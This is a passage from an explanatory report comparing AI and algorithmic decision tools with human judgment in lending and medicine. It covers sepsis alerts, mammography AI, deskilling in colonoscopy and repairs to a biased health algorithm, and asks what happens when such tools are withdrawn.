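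Pandemic relief loans under the Paycheck Protection Program avoided much of this difficulty. The American government guaranteed every loan in full and fixed its terms, so lenders had no reason to fear default. But they received far more applications than they could handle, and mostly decided for themselves whom to serve first. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues estimated owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans from highly automated online lenders and 3.3% of those from small banks.

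Much of that difference arose because online lenders made smaller loans and served areas with few bank branches. Two other comparisons provide better evidence about automation itself. Some smaller banks automated their processing during the programme, and the share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that didn't automate. After adjusting for loan size and business type, the increase was 4.3 points.

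Howell and colleagues also studied about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to different lenders more or less at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned businesses were 12% less likely to get the loan than similar businesses, while online lenders had no such gap. When the marketplace sent their application to a conventional lender, Black-owned businesses were also 16% more likely than others to end up without a relief loan from any lender.

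One member of the research team worked for Ocrolus, a company that digitises financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. Still, the banks that automated provide good evidence that going back to manual processing would have meant fewer loans for Black business owners. The software checked things like payroll rather than predicting default, so a bank that uses a model to judge risk could get quite different results.

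### Better predictions with unequal benefits

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups without making predictions less accurate for anyone. Suppose an old score gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a 10% chance of default, which is right on average for both. A new model separates group A into 80 people with a 5% risk and 20 with a 30% risk, and group B into 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. The predictions improve for both groups, but 80 people in A can now get a cheaper loan, compared with 50 in B.

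In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), a study of American mortgages, Andreas Fuster and colleagues reported that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. They compared newer statistical models with older ones, so their finding gives a lender a reason to hesitate before upgrading, but no reason to think loan officers would be fairer.

Models can also have too little data about a group. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores were less reliable for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files contained less information. Suppose a lender accepts a default risk of up to 10%, and two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay. In the group with full files, 60 people are scored at a 5% risk, and the lender approves them. In the group with thin files, there is too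 little information to distinguish between applicants, so everyone is scored at 20% and the lender rejects all 100, including the 80 who would have repaid. The group's average risk is in fact 20%, so checking the average would not reveal the problem.

A loan officer could ask these applicants for rent receipts or talk to their employer. That might help, as it seems to have at the Chinese lender, but underwriters in the car loan experiment did worst on the complicated cases. A lender could also give the model more data, which helps only if the data predict repayment.

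### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's founders described a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits with a statistical model, and its customer service staff couldn't explain the difference.

The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no unlawful discrimination. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

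This answers the complaint that the bank treated women differently from equally creditworthy men. It doesn't settle whether credit histories are a fair measure, and the regulator warned that they can carry past discrimination into current scores. The regulator also didn't compare the model with loan officers. It did note in its report that before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex, American credit managers relied on intuition and women typically needed a man to co-sign. That history is a reason not to be nostalgic about human judgment, but a bank's staff today would be working under different laws.

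Goldman Sachs kept the model. Within days, the bank raised the credit limits of the two women in the public complaints, and it dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal. It later started a programme that told some rejected applicants how to qualify. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for a card.

The bank did withdraw a smaller scheme. For some applicants with little or no credit history, it had looked at their past purchases from Apple and offered those who passed a credit limit of up to $2,500. It ended the scheme after concluding that the data didn't make its decisions more accurate. Such applicants were then rejected automatically, without review by a loan officer. The bank could defend ending the scheme on grounds of accuracy, but they lost their only route to the card.

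### Earnest's model and its underwriters

Regulators who examine a lender's model sometimes find problems with its staff's decisions as well. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The announcement emphasised AI, but the settlement itself, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also makes serious allegations about human decisions. Earnest denies all the allegations.

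The state alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans had marked applicants down if former students of their college often defaulted, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. A separate rule automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model as they saw fit, and Earnest had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. Underwriters could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, for example, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. According to the state, Earnest then designed another model partly to replicate these decisions, and tested neither the models nor the underwriters for unfair effects.

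If Earnest had switched off its model in 2017, applicants would have depended entirely on those underwriters. Instead, it repaired the model by removing the college default rate that September, and it ended the immigration rule in 2023. The settlement bars Earnest from using either again. It also requires yearly fairness tests of the models, and yearly checks and training for any underwriters who use their own judgment.

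Earnest must also keep a record of each applicant's information, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the final decision and whether the borrower repaid. With these records, the company could check whether its underwriters improve on the model for the loans it makes. The settlement doesn't require this comparison and gives no error rates for the model or the underwriters.

### Fair-lending rules in 2026

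The complaint about college default rates relied partly on disparate impact, under which a lender can break the law by using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer loans, issued a rule, with an effective date of 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

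Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the law. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep checking for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the federal Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Massachusetts had argued that Earnest broke both the federal lending law and the state's ban on unfair business practices. If courts accept the new rule, a similar case would have to rest more on the state law.

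The change applies equally to loan officers and models, so it gives lenders no legal reason to prefer one over the other. But it weakens their incentive to measure gaps between groups, and a lender that stops measuring them won't know whether withdrawing a model would widen or narrow the gaps.

Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons, which could be difficult for those that use language models. Earnest allegedly had trouble doing this with simpler technology. According to the state, the company's software sometimes failed to produce a reason, and an employee then had to work one out without being able to see how the model had reached its decision.

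## What happened in medicine when clinical AI was switched on or off?

Several hospitals have tested AI tools on tens of thousands of patients by switching a tool on for some and off for others, then counting how many died or how many cancers doctors found. The results give a fairly good idea of what patients would lose if a hospital dropped certain tools, from almost nothing to about a fifth of the cancers found at screening. Doctors who have worked with a tool for a while may also perform worse without it than they did before it arrived, a complication that hardly came up with loans or job applications.

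### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies many of these hospitals with electronic records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

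| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays in the test | 38,455 |
| Sepsis | 2,552 |
| Score high enough for an alert | 6,971 |
| Sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms. The last row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to switch the model off. Without the model, 183 patients would have lost a warning that might have sped up their treatment, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert. In the other 660 cases that the model caught, clinicians gave antibiotics in time. The loss would be larger if alerts had prompted some of those timely antibiotics.

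One likely weakness of Epic's sepsis model was that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic and its critics also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

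The University of Michigan had already paused the sepsis alerts once, in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital's first COVID-19 patient had arrived a few weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and staff got 43% more alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

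Nobody checked how many of those alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. The pause was still reasonable, because overstretched nurses can't respond to every alert. But the hospital paused the alerts more than a year before anyone published figures on how rarely the model caught what clinicians had missed. It later resumed them and kept the original model until moving to a new version in November 2024.

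### The redesigned model

Epic released that second version in 2022. Hospitals can tune it to their own past patients, and Epic says it addressed the earlier criticisms of its method. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The original model ran silently alongside it, so both versions scored the same patients.

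| Range across the four health systems | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| How often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the new model was ahead of clinicians. They counted a prediction as correct only if it came before someone first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (used to judge how severe sepsis is). The model did almost as well under this stricter test. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the health system. A hospital that switched it off would therefore lose some advance notice, which was much less true of the original model.

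This comparison still doesn't show how well clinicians do without the model, because they were receiving its alerts. The researchers also counted a case as sepsis only if someone had eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study leaves out the worst human errors, in which nobody recognised the infection.

The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model had a usable score. Staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours.

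All four health systems had tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning. The results also depend on how researchers evaluate the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge such models by each patient's highest score. This makes a model look better if it produces a new score every 15 minutes, because it has hundreds of chances to flag a patient during a long stay. When Wong and colleagues instead judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the redesigned model's results fell from 82–92% to 75–86%.

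In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. They could switch to the repaired version Epic has already made, rather than keep the original or go without a model, but they would need to check it on their own patients first.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

A mediocre alert may help if staff respond well to it, so accuracy figures aren't enough to judge whether an alert is worth having. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, in late 2019. The model scored every patient, but the hospital silenced the alerts for 313 patients in the standard care group. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the standard care group. Over the next four weeks, the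 alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the standard care group.

This was the original model, which had done so badly in Michigan. Both results can be right. The Michigan researchers tested the model over whole hospital stays, while the trial covered an emergency department, and sepsis that begins before patients arrive is generally easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. The alerts at MetroHealth also went to both pharmacists and doctors. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, said in a statement from Case Western Reserve University that earlier studies had judged the score in isolation, which isn't how a hospital would use it.

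The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler alert with 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. The software checked for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and raised an alert if a patient had two of these within 12 hours. Wards started getting the alerts in random order, and the software ran silently on each ward until then.

In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those without it. After adjusting for timing and differences between wards, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. The adjustment was reasonable because patients with the alert tended to come later in the pandemic and were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the adjustment being right. Patients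 with the alert were also more likely to start dialysis and to catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

Other research mostly suggests a modest benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients in England's health service. Deaths fell at all three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools, but they had already been falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. After the researchers accounted for that trend, two of the three groups still had a significant drop.

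Wong and colleagues say that Epic's new model is more accurate than the three-sign rule. But a large trial has measured the rule's effect on deaths, while their study didn't measure the new model's. A hospital that gave up Epic's model could use the rule instead, so clinicians would still have an alert.

Very little research has followed patients after a hospital removed an alert. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* comes closest, though the hospital interrupted a manual system, in which staff checked patients for signs of infection. Deaths among patients with sepsis fell from 50.0% to 32.2% after the checks began, and the rate was 37.9% after they were interrupted. That increase could easily be chance, because there were only 59 patients in the period before the interruption and 95 in the period after it.

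A hospital could learn far more, with little extra work, by switching off the alerts and leaving the scoring on. It could then count the patients the model would have flagged whose condition clinicians recognised late. The software worked this way for the comparison groups in both trials.

### Mammograms with two generations of software

Since the late 1990s, American clinics have used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The software became routine before anyone had good evidence that it helped. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with or without it. The radiologists caught about 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it, and raised false alarms at about the same rate. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it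 were less likely to catch a cancer when they had it.

Clinics chose whether to use the software, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. But a clinic that switched it off would probably have lost no accuracy and saved some money.

Newer systems have done much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial led by Kristina Lång, compared this with having AI first score each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and they could all see the AI's assessment. *The Lancet* published the final results in early 2026.

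| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Some of the 76 extra cancers found with AI may grow too slowly to ever cause harm, so finding them isn't necessarily a benefit. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a better measure of what screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the uncertainty ranges from about a third fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI didn't make screening appreciably worse, and weaker evidence that it prevented missed cancers. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

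MASAI measured the fallback process unusually well, because Sweden would return to having two radiologists read each mammogram if it dropped the AI, provided it had enough radiologists. At the rates in the trial, radiologists who can screen 53,000 women with AI could screen only about 29,500 without it. A region that couldn't hire more would have to screen women less often or let one radiologist read each mammogram alone, and the trial didn't test either option.

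The radiologists in the comparison group may also have been better than those who would take over after a decade of reading with AI.

### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancer. AI can help by drawing a box around a suspected growth on the screen. This assistance raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by an average of about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

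*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres did so at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, which switched AI on or off according to the date. The comparison covered the three months before and after the introduction, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures following the change. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

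| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in unaided work has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and motivated when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less with an AI tool, and another in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

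Several other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many of the studied colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, though the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had partly been luck. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the harm to patients may be smaller than one would infer from the headline figure.

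Deskilling, the loss of human ability after a period of relying on a system, is a plausible explanation for these results but far from proven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only this study.

A Norwegian trial has since tested something closer to withdrawing AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

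| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the less experienced nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after the AI was switched off than before it was switched on. The less experienced doctors did better while using it, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. Switching the AI on or off made no clear difference for the experienced doctors.

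Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped completely. Perhaps reliance on AI wears off once doctors know it isn't coming back. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate after removal of between about 23% and 31%, and a drop to 23% would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and others, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unaided work, but it lasted three years, and learning could have hidden a loss of skill there too.

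### Why the old baseline can be the wrong one

Suppose one of the Polish centres wanted to drop its AI and had only the overall figures to go on. With the AI, it finds adenomas in 253 of every 1,000 patients. If it used its records from before the AI arrived, it would expect to find them in 284 without the AI, so it would expect the withdrawal to help 31 patients. If it used its recent results on days without AI, it would expect only 224, so it would expect the withdrawal to harm 29.

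These differences are small enough that chance could account for much of them, but the problem is general, because a human baseline from before a system arrived describes people who had never worked with it. The recent figure is a better guide to the first weeks after the system is withdrawn. If the Norwegian result holds elsewhere, performance might then recover, and the older figure would become more relevant. Nobody has measured how long that takes, so a hospital should probably plan for extra checks in the meantime.

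The same problem affects the case for adopting AI. A trial that alternates between AI-assisted and unaided work would compare 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and find an improvement. If using the AI had lowered the unaided figure, that improvement would include the reversal of a decline the AI had caused. Budzyń and colleagues think this may explain part of the benefit in the earlier randomised trials.

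### Keeping human judgement separate

One response is to stop showing people the AI's answer before they have given their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *Beyond AI advice*, where a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets rather than a hospital trial. The datasets covered subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake news, and in each one some people had judged cases alone while others had received an AI's advice. The researchers calculated how every possible pair of unaided people would have done in combination with the AI. In all ten datasets, these combinations did better than the people who had received advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

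The gain came from cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, about a third of the total.

| | AI was right (21 of 100 cases) | AI was wrong (13 of 100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person's casting vote was right | 71% | 47% |

People given advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Of the 34 disputed cases in every 100, they got about 18 right, compared with 21 for the casting vote. The casting vote did better because the AI was right more often than not. When the AI was wrong, the casting vote did much worse than a doctor who kept their first answer, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. If a hospital's AI makes most of its errors on one group of patients, adopting the casting vote could therefore make that group worse off, even if overall accuracy rose.

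It also takes more work, because a second person had to look at between 22% and 49% of cases. In one set, where people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, the deciding vote was little better than chance, and advice with an explanation sometimes worked better.

If the AI might be withdrawn, the main advantage of this method is that the first person always judges without help. A hospital would know at any time how well its current staff do on current patients, without relying on old records. It is less certain that their skills would hold up, since the Polish doctors worked unaided on nearly half their colonoscopies and still found fewer adenomas. The method also suits images better than live procedures, because two radiologists can look at the same scan, but patients would not want a second colonoscopy to settle a disagreement.

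### AI that diagnoses difficult cases

The tools described so far each look for one thing, but newer systems work through a whole diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming the illness. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

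The physicians' score depends a good deal on their working conditions. In an earlier version of the test, which Microsoft described in 2025, physicians couldn't consult books, colleagues or software, and they solved about 20% of cases from the same journal. The two groups of physicians may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show exactly how much the reference materials helped.

The result on emergency cases is more relevant for most hospitals. The journal's cases are famous for being obscure, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so a fair human comparison for those cases would be a team from several specialties with a few days to think. Generalists do handle ordinary emergencies, and on those cases the AI was still ahead by 33 percentage points. A doctor in an emergency department can also see and examine the patient, which a simulated case doesn't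 allow. That might close some of the gap, but it would have to help a lot to close all of it.

The study tested the AI alone, but a hospital would probably use it to advise doctors. If the doctors often ignored its advice, as people did in the data that Berger and colleagues used, the loss from withdrawing it could be much smaller than 33 points. A correct diagnosis also doesn't always change the patient's outcome. Still, with a gap this wide, a hospital that found a fault in the AI would be taking a serious risk if it switched the AI off without knowing how well its own doctors would do.

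### Ordinary reasons for dropping a tool

When hospitals drop AI tools, the reasons are often mundane. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reported in November that technology chiefs were getting rid of tools that patients had ignored or that Epic had made redundant. One was an online guide at Baptist Health South Florida meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable care was available.

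Becker's Hospital Review also describes a hospital group in Louisiana that cancelled a billing tool before using it, because the tool was far harder to install than the vendor had said. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial tool for clinical notes over privacy concerns and built its own. John Muir Health, also in California, kept several disappointing pilots going because the vendors were still making improvements.

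Withdrawals like these need much less study than switching off a sepsis alert does. Dropping a tool that hardly anyone uses changes few patients' care, and a hospital that replaces one vendor's product with another's isn't going back to human decisions.

Inaccuracy can still lead a hospital to drop an AI tool. Bruce (2026), in *The pilot we killed*, reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry, a database of cancer cases, after the tool's accuracy levelled off at nearly 80%. Whether that is too low depends on how staff would use the tool. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to complete a record by hand, and the AI gets 80% of records right. If checking the AI's version takes 10 minutes and redoing a wrong one takes another 30, the average is 16 minutes, so the tool saves 14 minutes per record. If checking takes 25 minutes because staff must reread most of the patient's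 file, the average is 31 minutes and the hospital is better off without the tool.

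## Which is easier to correct, a model or the people it would replace?

Epic redesigned its sepsis model after critics exposed its weaknesses, and hospitals could then install the new version, but they had no equivalent way to update their doctors' judgment. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who has studied bias in both people and software, thinks algorithms are generally easier to correct than people. If he is right, an organisation deciding whether to withdraw a model should compare how well the model and the staff perform now and how much each could improve.

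In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) contrasted two studies he had worked on. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand ran an experiment on racial discrimination by employers. They spent months faxing invented CVs and waiting for calls, and they still couldn't tell which employers were at fault. The second study examined an algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers could in effect query it about hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the outputs, and they soon had a prototype that fixed the problem.

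Ludwig and Mullainathan make a similar argument about courts, but they add the condition that outsiders can access the algorithm and its owners have a reason to fix it. Correcting a person or a model means noticing the fault, finding its cause, changing something, checking that the change worked, and applying it to every decision. Algorithms have a much larger advantage in some of these steps than in others.

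### Tracing a model's bias to its cause

The health algorithm picks patients for programmes that offer extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward anyone scoring in the top 3%. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

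The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and what its makers had trained it to predict, which was each patient's medical costs over the next year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

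Researchers can sometimes find the cause of human errors too, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges who misinterpreted out-of-state addresses. But establishing this took tens of thousands of cases, and the finding describes a tendency among judges without explaining why one of them jailed a particular defendant. Asking the judge may not help, because people often construct explanations for their behaviour afterwards.

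The health algorithm's fault still went unnoticed for years. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see a model's output one patient at a time, so they can't judge how it performs across a population. A routine audit would also have missed the fault, because it would have compared the predictions with actual costs and found them accurate. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) warns that no automated check can reveal that a model is predicting the wrong thing, so somebody has to say what it should predict and then measure that.

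### Changing what the model predicts

Obermeyer and Powers's team trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
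| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for more of the illness but included fewer of the expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

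The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was likely because the new target included health, which the count of conditions also measures. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, since a patient has to see a doctor to get one. But Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients with the same original scores, so the way the team counted illnesses doesn't fully explain the bias.

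The study also shows how much doctors corrected the algorithm. They could review patients with scores above the middle of the range and decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. In this case, changing the target would have raised the share of Black patients far more than relying on doctors to override the scores. However, the doctors had all seen the scores, so the study doesn't show whom they would have chosen without them.

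Some repairs need new data. The playbook describes an organisation that wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on everyone would treat untested patients as healthy, though some had never been tested because they couldn't get to a doctor. The organisation trained its model only on people with a test result, used it to predict who else was at risk, and planned to send home testing kits to those people. The kits would partly solve the selective labels problem, because the organisation would learn the outcomes of people it would otherwise have missed.

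### Whether the repair reached patients

It is unclear how many patients benefited from the repaired health algorithm. In their 2019 article, Obermeyer and colleagues described only a plan to include the improvements in a future version. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other data to choose patients. According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer also defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and urged its customers to make sure underserved patients got effective care. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

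Mullainathan wrote in December 2019 that many health systems had accepted his team's free help in building an unbiased version of the algorithm. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying that similar changes worked with other partners, in healthcare and elsewhere. But Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024) that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He has a stake in the subject because he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, but his statement also counts against his own side's optimism about repairs.

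Few researchers have tested whether repairs work in practice. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Of these, 85% reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in a real clinical setting. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a repair that failed. These results are a good reason to try a repair, but a hospital would still need to test it on its own patients.

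### Training people to be less biased

Many organisations try to reduce bias among their staff with implicit bias training, which teaches people about associations, such as one between race and danger, that may influence them without their noticing. In a 2019 survey cited by the Council on Criminal Justice, 69% of 150 large American police departments offered it.

The evidence that such training changes behaviour is poor. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Most studies tested only the short-term effects of a single session. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and changes in test scores didn't lead to changes in behaviour, which is a problem for any course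 that aims to change behaviour by reducing implicit bias.

Police trials have tested behaviour on the job. In 2018 New York's police department began implicit bias training for its 36,000 officers, and the John F. Finn Institute's *Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* evaluated its effect on patrol officers. Groups of officers took the one-day course at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had taken it with those still waiting. They found no clear reduction in racial disparities in stops, arrests, searches or use of force among the more than 14,000 officers studied. Glaser (2024), in *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, says that recent assessments have found, at best, no effect on disparities in what officers do in the field.

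People who take implicit-bias courses often think they worked. *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training* reports on a day-long course for 3,764 police officers. Right after it, officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to address it, but a month later only the gain in knowledge remained. Yet WashU's *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers’ behavior, study finds* quotes officers who said the training had opened their eyes. In *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course*, 42 of the 56 clinicians who replied said the course had affected their teaching or practice, but 63 others didn't reply and nobody checked what any of them did.

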